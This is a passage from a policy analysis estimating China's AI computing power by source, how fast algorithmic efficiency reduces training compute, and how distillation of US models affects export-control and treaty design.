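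Governments have made little use of these records so far. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would tell him. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but never put the requirement into effect. The November rule does pressure suppliers to ask who owns a foreign data centre, because it presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use if the data centre cannot or will not disclose its owner.

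However, a strict policy on cloud access could make monitoring harder. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington may have left access open on purpose, because it lets the government see what Chinese technology companies are doing and gives it leverage for later. Washington would lose that information about companies that switched from rented Nvidia chips to smuggled ones or to Huawei's. Licensing large customers and requiring reports from their suppliers would preserve more of it than a complete ban.

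### China's computing power by source

The table compares four estimates in H100e. The first three are of the total stock of chips around the end of 2025 or early 2026. The last column is a forecast, made in the first half of 2026, of what China would add that year. It was originally in B300-equivalents, and the table converts it at 2.5 H100e per B300, the approximate ratio of their 8-bit speeds. Ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, except Corvino's, which comes from varying one assumption.

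| Source | Epoch AI | Zakaria (supply) | Corvino, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (demand) | Forecast of additions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | no separate figure | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) | not split by source | 320,000, including smuggled chips |
| Licensed | no separate figure | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | not split by source | 480,000 |
| Smuggled | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | not split by source | included under domestic |
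| Rented abroad | apparently excluded | 1,026,000 (600,000–1.8 million) | not split by source | excluded |
| Total | about 2 million | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | 2.8 million (1.9–5.6 million) | 800,000 (375,000–1.5 million) |

Epoch AI's total follows from its statement that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power. The total is consistent with Zakaria's figures if rented chips are excluded. His domestic and licensed chips plus Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100e come to 2.02 million, of which 33% is smuggled. The two estimates are not independent, since Zakaria took most of his chip counts from Epoch AI.

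Adding up the sources can count some chips twice. Huawei chips with smuggled memory or TSMC dies should be counted only as domestic production. Megaspeed's chips could count as either rented or smuggled, depending on whether they stayed in Malaysia. Rented chips also appear in the totals of the companies and countries that host them, so a world table should count them only once.

The figure for rented compute is the least reliable. Zakaria scaled up the total from known projects to allow for undiscovered ones. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. According to Garcia Herrero, the Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips make up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. The share is already 36% in Zakaria's figures.

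Corvino approached the question from the other side, by estimating how much computing Chinese AI services need. The match with Zakaria's 2.8 million looks impressive, but it depends on a debatable step. Corvino estimates that running finished models keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Because deployed chips are busy only about 55% of the time, this requires 431,000. Training needs another 128,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are operating at any moment:

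(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

This appears to count idle time twice, since the 431,000 and 128,000 already include chips that are waiting for work. Corvino's yearly training total of 298 million chip-hours equals about 34,000 chips running constantly. Using only the busy chips gives

(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million

Using 10% instead of 20% would give 2.7 million, and using 30% would give 0.9 million. The demand estimate is therefore consistent with Zakaria's total but is only weak evidence for it.

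Another check comes from a Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of Zakaria's article, that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million PFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit. A domestic stock of 1.5 to 2 million H100e therefore seems reasonable, though the true figure could easily lie outside that range.

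### Did licensed chips supply 60% of the growth in 2026?

According to the forecast in the table, licensed imports would provide about 60% of the computing power that China acquired in 2026, but they fell far short. The forecast implies about 480,000 H200s, or 650,000 if the conversion uses total processing power instead of 8-bit speed. Even if each of the ten approved companies had received 10,000 H200s, the mainland would have gained only 100,000.

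Huawei's expected output for the year is about 867,000 H100e. Epoch AI has no smuggling estimate for 2026, but if smugglers matched their 2025 total of 480,000, the licensed chips would make up about 7% of the growth. Including the chips stuck in Hong Kong would raise the share to about a third. The forecast may have been nearly right about how many H200s would leave the United States, but it was wrong about how many Beijing would let in.

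On these assumptions, China will have roughly 3.3 to 3.5 million H100e inside the country at the end of 2026, before subtracting chips that have failed or gone out of use. Nvidia's output in 2026 alone should be about seven times as large.

### Does selling chips slow China's own industry?

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years arguing that the United States should not give up the Chinese market. On this view, Chinese laboratories that can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to help Huawei improve its own, and Huawei loses revenue. Some evidence supports this: ByteDance and Tencent prefer to train on Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek worked on adapting V4 to Chinese chips when Nvidia's were scarce. American companies would also earn money from the sales, which Washington could later threaten to cut off.

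Opponents answer that Beijing will not let imports displace its own industry. Chan testified to a US House committee that China is aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing refused most H200s because it would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. If he is right, Washington cannot slow China's shift to domestic chips much by allowing more sales, because Beijing can limit purchases whenever they threaten Huawei.

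The refusal also partly supports the other side. Chinese officials would have little reason to block cheap and powerful chips unless they thought imports would weaken domestic producers. They seem to accept Huang's account of how the market works, and have acted to prevent the result he wants. Letting in about 10,000 chips per company may give the leading laboratories some of what Huawei cannot supply while reserving most of the market for Chinese firms.

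For the next year or two, the case for denying Nvidia chips to Chinese companies is stronger than the case for selling them. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, so denial cannot quickly raise its output. Selling the chips adds to China's computing power without taking many sales from Huawei. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would provide about 70% as much computing power as all the chips Huawei expects to make this year.

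The longer-term answer is less clear. Secure demand makes it easier for Huawei and its suppliers to invest in factories, and years of use should improve their software. American controls have probably contributed to both. But Beijing also supports its chipmakers for its own reasons, and nobody can know how fast they would have grown if Nvidia had kept selling freely. Sales might at most have delayed a Chinese supply chain, and they would have given Chinese laboratories more compute in the meantime.

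Beijing's response to the new limits on renting will indicate its priorities. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after Washington announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Garcia Herrero notes that China can still use its control of rare earths as leverage. If Beijing releases the Hong Kong chips once its companies lose access to rented ones, that would suggest it tolerates dependence on Nvidia when the shortage becomes severe. Washington will gain little by offering chips in negotiations over AI if Beijing leaves them in storage.

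## How fast algorithms reduce the compute a model needs

The number of chips China has only partly determines what its developers can train, because better methods keep reducing the compute a model needs. By most estimates, that compute falls by a factor of two to three each year, or 8 to 27 over three years, though the uncertainty is large. Many past gains came from methods that work best in very large training runs, so a developer with a small cluster may have gained much less.

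### Why some gains grow with scale

Researchers express an improvement in training methods as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method reaches some level of performance with compute *C*. If a new method reaches the same level with only

*C* ÷ *f*(*C*)

then *f*(*C*) is the gain. A gain of 4 means that a quarter of the compute is now enough. The improvement can come from the design of the model, the way it learns or the text it learns from.

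The gain is written as a function of *C* because it often depends on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design has a gain of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

The reason lies in how models improve with compute. A language model's prediction error, or loss, falls towards a floor roughly as a power law:

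*L* − *F* = *a* × *C*^(−α)

*L* is the loss, *F* is the floor, and the exponent α measures how quickly extra compute pays off. A new method that lowers *a* but leaves α alone saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. If the new method instead has a larger exponent, β, the gain grows with the size of the run:

*f*(*C*) ∝ *C*^(1 − α/β)

Large developers gain more from such a method than small ones do. They are also more likely to discover it, because it may show little or no advantage in a small-scale test.

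### Estimates from published models

Hernandez and Brown made an early measurement in image recognition. They rebuilt a series of open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, did the same for text with statistics instead of new training runs. They fitted a model to the published results of hundreds of language models, to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Their estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, and fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. (Spread evenly over eleven years, 22,000-fold is a halving every nine months, so the two figures differ slightly.)

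The weakness of this approach is that developers with better methods also tended to use more compute, so the effect of one can be attributed to the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten. The yearly gain would then be about 2 instead of 2.8.

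The 2024 paper measured how well models predict text, but an agreement is more concerned with what they can do. Benchmarks test abilities more directly, though most of them become too easy within a few years, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale by assuming that

score = σ(*s* × (*K* − *D*))

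where *K* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *s* is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models then have comparable capability values even if they never took the same test, so researchers can look for equally capable models from different years and compare the compute behind them.

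Estimates of efficiency gains made this way are higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. They may be higher partly because benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which measures of text prediction leave out. The scale reduces all abilities to one number, and the fit is visibly worse where developers specialise. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on one that uses images.

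Estimates can also differ because they are based on different models. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a 60-fold yearly gain for developers who are matching an existing capability. A commenter replied that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute. Anyone who later matched such a model with ordinary methods would seem to have made a huge advance. These gains are real, and they matter if negotiators base a compute limit on a wastefully trained model, but they do not show how quickly the best methods are improving.

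*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known figures that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their closeness is mostly a coincidence. The six-month figure comes from a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the efficiency gain was about fourfold a year. The 7½-month figure is for the cost of running models, not the compute needed to train them, and that cost has fallen largely through distillation.

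Tadepalli (2026), of the research institute GovAI, combined four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The central estimate is that algorithms reduce the compute a model needs by a factor of about 2.5 a year (0.92 log points), with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli needed a figure for running models and prioritized evidence about that, so the result is only a rough guide to training. The underlying sources disagree by an order of magnitude, which shows how little researchers know about the rate.

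### Two changes behind most of the past gains

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, first tested individual improvements by changing one component at a time in a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

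The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Forecasts that multiply the published gains of many small improvements will therefore tend to be too high.

They then trained models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see which gains grew with scale. A modern Transformer and one without the improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same scaling exponent, so those improvements saved about the same fraction of compute at each size. The LSTM had a clearly worse exponent. The Transformer matched it with 7.9 times less compute at a modest loss target and 29 times less at a harder one. Extrapolating to the size of 2017 training runs gave a gain of about 77 times.

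The other scale-dependent change was a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. A rule published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they learned from. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected the rule in 2022 by showing that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older rule wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

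Gundlach and colleagues combined these results and extended them to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023. The gains multiply, so the last column divides up the total using logarithms.

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
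| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

These figures come from the paper's current version. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930, with close to 90% of it scale-dependent. Both versions reach the same conclusion about scale, but their totals differ by a factor of two. A difference that large is unsurprising because the researchers extended a trend from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, which greatly magnifies any small error in the LSTM's exponent. They also relied on other papers for the effect of mixture-of-experts designs and left out gains from better data.

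The experiments show that a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress can mislead, because the rate depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in size, using more compute for each one. At the historical pace of compute growth, their efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at about 2. The comparison with the LSTM shows rapid algorithmic progress even though every model in the series uses the same algorithm.

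### What happens to these gains when compute stops growing

An agreement that capped training runs would stop this part of the growth. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from regulation or a shortage of chips or energy, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. With less compute, researchers would get less from existing methods and find it harder to recognise better ones.

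Davidson thinks the effect is small, at least for the rates that AI companies probably quote in private. His example, again with invented numbers, is a company that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

To measure how much the new methods help without extra compute, the company should test them at 10^25 FLOP. They might then match the old methods at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. The correction is small because compute grew only threefold between the two models.

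The two arguments are compatible. Gundlach and colleagues compare methods across more than a decade, during which compute grew by many orders of magnitude, while Davidson compares methods from consecutive years. Under a cap on compute, developers would no longer benefit from using old inventions at ever larger scales, but they could still make new ones. Their pace would depend on how often something as important as the Transformer appears, and two large changes in eleven years are too few to estimate that.

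Better training data could also keep improving. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each year. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 over the six years, and better model designs gave 3.7. The two were mostly independent, so together they would give roughly

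12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44

or 1.9 a year. This happened at a fixed and very small scale, so it does not depend on growing compute.

Better data may help large models less than small ones. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text. A large model can also learn from poorer text, and strict filtering may leave too little to train it on. Patel and Han also think better designs were valuable mainly because they prevented failures during training, which made very large runs possible. A measure of saved compute doesn't count that benefit.

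### The same capability after three years

The table applies these rates to a fixed level of capability. The fivefold rate is an illustration, well above Tadepalli's central estimate but within the range.

| Basis | Gain per year | Reduction in compute after three years | Years until a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, scale-independent gains only | 1.09 | 1.3 times | 26 |
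| Patel and Han, runs of up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.9 | 7 times | 3.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains, with growing compute | 2.1 | 9 times | 3.1 |
| Tadepalli, four estimates combined | 2.5 | 16 times | 2.5 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 | 23 times | 2.2 |
| Illustrative fast rate | 5 | 125 times | 1.4 |

The lowest figure is too low to plan around because it holds only if data does not improve and nobody finds another scale-dependent method. Such methods also help models below the frontier. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the strictest draft treaty, is far larger than the 2023 run to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their results, so a developer at that limit would get most of the benefit of a new method.

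The high figures are harder to dismiss than they were a few years ago. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies, which would cut the compute a model needs a thousandfold in three years. He suspects that companies calculate these gains as in his example, so the gain at constant compute would be somewhat smaller. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is based on a threefold yearly gain, which would cut the compute needed 27-fold over the same period. That rate is a sensible central assumption for training, but negotiators should prepare for compute needs to fall much faster.

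### What OpenAI's loss figures show

In November 2026 OpenAI released the first detailed public record of how a leading company's pre-training has improved. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports loss values for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using this measure as a basis for shared safety limits.

The measure is called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it: show the model some text, note the probability *p* that it gives to each token that actually comes next, and average the negative logarithms:

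*L* = −(1 ÷ *n*) × Σ ln *p*

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI used text from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of the 13 released models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it.

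This does not mean that algorithms now improve seven times as fast, because loss depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for small Transformers. With that exponent, cutting the gap between the loss and its floor by a fifth takes about ten times as much effective compute, which could come from ten times as many chips or from methods ten times as efficient. OpenAI's chart shows the loss by date, and Raschka regrets that it does not show training compute, which would separate the effect of more chips from that of better methods.

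Under the power law, if effective compute grows at a steady percentage rate, the loss falls more and more slowly as it approaches its floor. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute must therefore have grown at least seven times as fast in logarithmic terms. If OpenAI had kept up with the usual trends before 2026, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, its effective compute would have grown about 12-fold a year. Seven times that logarithmic rate would be an increase of more than ten million-fold a year, which is not credible, so OpenAI's pre-training must have advanced unusually slowly before 2026.

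Individual models fit this pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall sharply with GPT-5.3. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) draws on public statements and industry reports to suggest that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research in one model, and then used the compute it had built up for a series of larger runs.

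On this account, the sudden fall combines delayed efficiency gains with delayed growth in compute. If so, the average over the whole period, about 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the long-term pace than either of METR's two lines. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency gains, more than additional compute, explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Public data are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

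The measurement itself may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it splits text into tokens, and if it did not correct for this, the older and newer losses are not quite comparable. The test text is all code, so a model trained on a larger share of code could score better without being more efficient in general. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

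Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that its models' loss has also fallen over time. The two companies' curves would be far more useful for measuring efficiency if both companies also disclosed the compute used to train each model.

### Gains that pre-training loss leaves out

Loss measures only pre-training, and much recent progress came later in development. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model, had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The two models are 0.74 units apart on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, and the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units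 a year, so OpenAI gained more than a year's worth of progress without a better base model.

Some of that gain required more compute, since reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning both use a lot of it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but made the models considerably more expensive to run. A limit on training compute that left out reinforcement learning would not cover this way of improving models.

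Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit would not let developers build better base models as pre-training became more efficient. But inspectors would have to test the model itself on agreed text instead of counting chips, so they could not check a model they didn't know existed.

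A cap on loss would also leave developers free to improve everything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pre-training, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all open-weight reasoning models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. According to Lorica, Anthropic raised a similar concern in its response to OpenAI, that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

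### Whether AI will speed up its own efficiency gains

All these rates describe a period when people did most of the research. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. Patel and Han credit the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the observation that better data might be among the first results, since an AI system can propose many datasets, train small models on them and keep whatever works.

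Tadepalli examines whether the process could sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. One condition is that efficiency must grow faster than the research effort behind it:

*r* = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The ratio divides the yearly growth in efficiency by the growth in research staff at leading laboratories, both in log points. If it is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. More efficient models then supply more automated research, so progress accelerates. For this to happen, AI must also become able to do a growing share of research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure is not a probability, because the simulations only sample the range of published estimates and ignore the compute that researchers need for experiments.

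The result is still a problem for an agreement that relies on chips, because efficiency gains could still accelerate under a freeze on chip production. Knowing the efficiency rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the simulations, more than all the other inputs combined.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

Efficiency gains help both leading developers and those behind them, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues. As training gets cheaper, more developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and each developer can achieve more with the compute it already has (the performance effect). The largest developers therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

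Suppose one developer has enough compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP and another for only 10^24. If algorithms become ten times more efficient, the smaller developer can match what used to take 10^25 FLOP, while the larger one can do what would have taken 10^27. The larger developer still has a 100-fold advantage. A second tenfold gain brings the smaller developer to its rival's original capability. The two gains together take five years at Tadepalli's central rate and just under three at fivefold a year, but the larger developer will have advanced further by then.

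Scale-dependent methods widen the gap between larger and smaller developers. The 63% yearly growth in the earlier example implies that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If the larger developer has 100 times its rival's compute, Transformers give it a lead that would have required nearly 500 times the rival's compute with LSTMs.

The access effect is already visible among small companies. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, which develops AI for programming, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run cost around $500,000 and used roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half as much compute as GPT-3. On the assumptions used earlier for the treaty thresholds, fewer than 20 H100s could complete the run in 100 days. The gain was 45-fold on research papers, 48-fold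 on private code and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. These figures compare Magic with publicly available models, whose developers may not have had the most efficient methods. Matching the base model also does not reproduce DeepSeek's post-training.

Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument supports export controls as a way to keep a lead. If American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones and both use equally good methods, better methods need not close the gap. The lead is less secure if their methods differ. American companies keep many of their methods secret, which slows the access effect, while Chinese laboratories publish more and have a strong incentive to save compute. A Chinese laboratory five times as efficient as its American rival would offset a fivefold disadvantage in chips for as long as it kept that efficiency advantage.

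The largest developers' lead gives much less protection against a capability that is dangerous in anyone's hands. If such a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, after three years at Tadepalli's central rate it would take about 6 × 10^23, which is below the threshold of even the strictest proposed ban. The largest developers might use their stronger models to build defences, but some dangers may have no adequate defence. To keep the capability out of reach, the parties would have to lower their compute limit about tenfold every two and a half years. At the ends of Tadepalli's range, the interval would be 14 months or five and a half years, and the parties would not know in advance which schedule was right.

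## Learning from stronger models: distillation and open weights

Better algorithms reduce the compute any developer needs to reach a given capability, but a developer that is behind can save even more by learning from a model someone else has already trained. It can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, or download published weights and train them further. In most recent measurements, leading Chinese models are three to eight months behind the American frontier. Some of them have matched earlier American models with about a tenth of the training compute. Copying probably explains part of this, though nobody has measured how much.

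### How distillation works

Distillation usually goes like this:

1. The developer collects tasks in an area it wants to improve, such as programming.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, answers them.
3. The developer removes bad answers, for example by running the code or having another model grade the text.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token.

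The student saves compute because it does not have to find good answers itself. Suppose it can solve a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. In reinforcement learning, it would need about 1,000 attempts for each success it could learn from, and it would learn nothing if it never succeeded. The teacher can supply a correct solution in one attempt, because its developer has already carried out the failed experiments and training runs behind that ability.

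Distillation is common and usually uncontroversial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

A Chinese university project shows how little compute the last step can take. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If each example had 5,000 tokens and the model went through them three times, this took

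6 × (72 × 10^9) × (10,750 × 5,000 × 3) ≈ 7 × 10^19 FLOP

Alibaba had pre-trained the model on about 18 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much. The token counts per example are guesses, but even if they were ten times too low, the ratio would still exceed 10,000. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training compute, so the same comparison can't be made with the teacher.

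### Published weights as a starting point

The Shanghai researchers could do this cheaply only because Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so they didn't have to train the model from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, both about five times the limit in the strictest draft treaty.

The Shanghai project used about 1/1,400 of the 10^23 FLOP that treaty would allow for further training of existing models. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could go undeclared under the treaty, could do the same computation in a little over an hour at half their peak 8-bit speed.

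Open-weight models can also serve as teachers, and their developers cannot see who is using them or block an account. Someone who has the weights can even train a student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the token it chose. If American companies completely stopped Chinese developers from using their models, those developers could still learn from the best open-weight ones.

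Cheap further training can improve selected skills, but as AsiaOne notes, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai project improved an existing model rather than creating a new o1.

### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission. Lawfare reports that Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

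Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China, published the most detailed figures. It said three Chinese companies had used false accounts and resellers. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a June letter to two senators in which Anthropic made a similar allegation about Alibaba.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
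|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

The Alibaba exchanges took place in just over six weeks. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data, and says MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Three US security agencies went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused these four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

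The public evidence for that stronger claim is thin, and part of the advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates they give for the distillation would still be too early.

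Anthropic's counts are more specific, but only Anthropic can check them. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the total at 44.8 million exchanges or more and labels the figures as unverified allegations by the provider. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, those exchanges would contain about 90 billion tokens, or 0.25% of what Meituan says it used to pre-train LongCat. Distilled data therefore cannot have replaced pre-training, but it could still have mattered a great deal in post-training, where a few thousand good examples can be useful.

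### Replies and countermeasures

AsiaOne reports that at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that in September, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

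American companies have responded mainly with technical defences. Anthropic looks for coordinated patterns across accounts, shares its findings with other companies and checks some types of customer more strictly. It is also trying to make its models' answers less useful for training. The security agencies similarly recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, though wrongly suspected customers would then get worse answers too. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic added restrictions on editing conversation histories in October, and that the US government had not put any of the accused developers on the Entity List over distillation by then.

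There are early signs that defences against distillation work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. These accounts are anonymous, and Chinese companies have a reason to blame American restrictions for their delays. But if the safeguards did help delay GLM-5.5, distillation was probably contributing more than a little to its development.

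The reports also help to test one of Anthropic's arguments for export controls, that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. Training on the teacher's answers takes very little compute. But the student first needs pre-training, and Anthropic says some of the companies used Claude to write tasks or grade answers for reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of compute. Chip controls therefore limit what a developer can do with copied data more than they limit the copying.

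### The falling price of running a model

Distillation also makes finished models cheaper to run, because a small student can take over some of a large teacher's work. Cottier and colleagues (2025), at Epoch AI, found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. That price has three parts:

price per task = *F* × *m* ÷ *h*

*F* is the number of operations the task takes, *h* is the number of operations a dollar's worth of hardware can do, and *m* is the seller's markup. Smaller models and better methods reduce *F*. Newer chips raise *h*, and competition lowers *m*.

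Public prices do not show how much each part contributed, so the following split is only an illustration. Suppose that in one year hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and sellers halve their markup. A 9-fold fall in price then leaves

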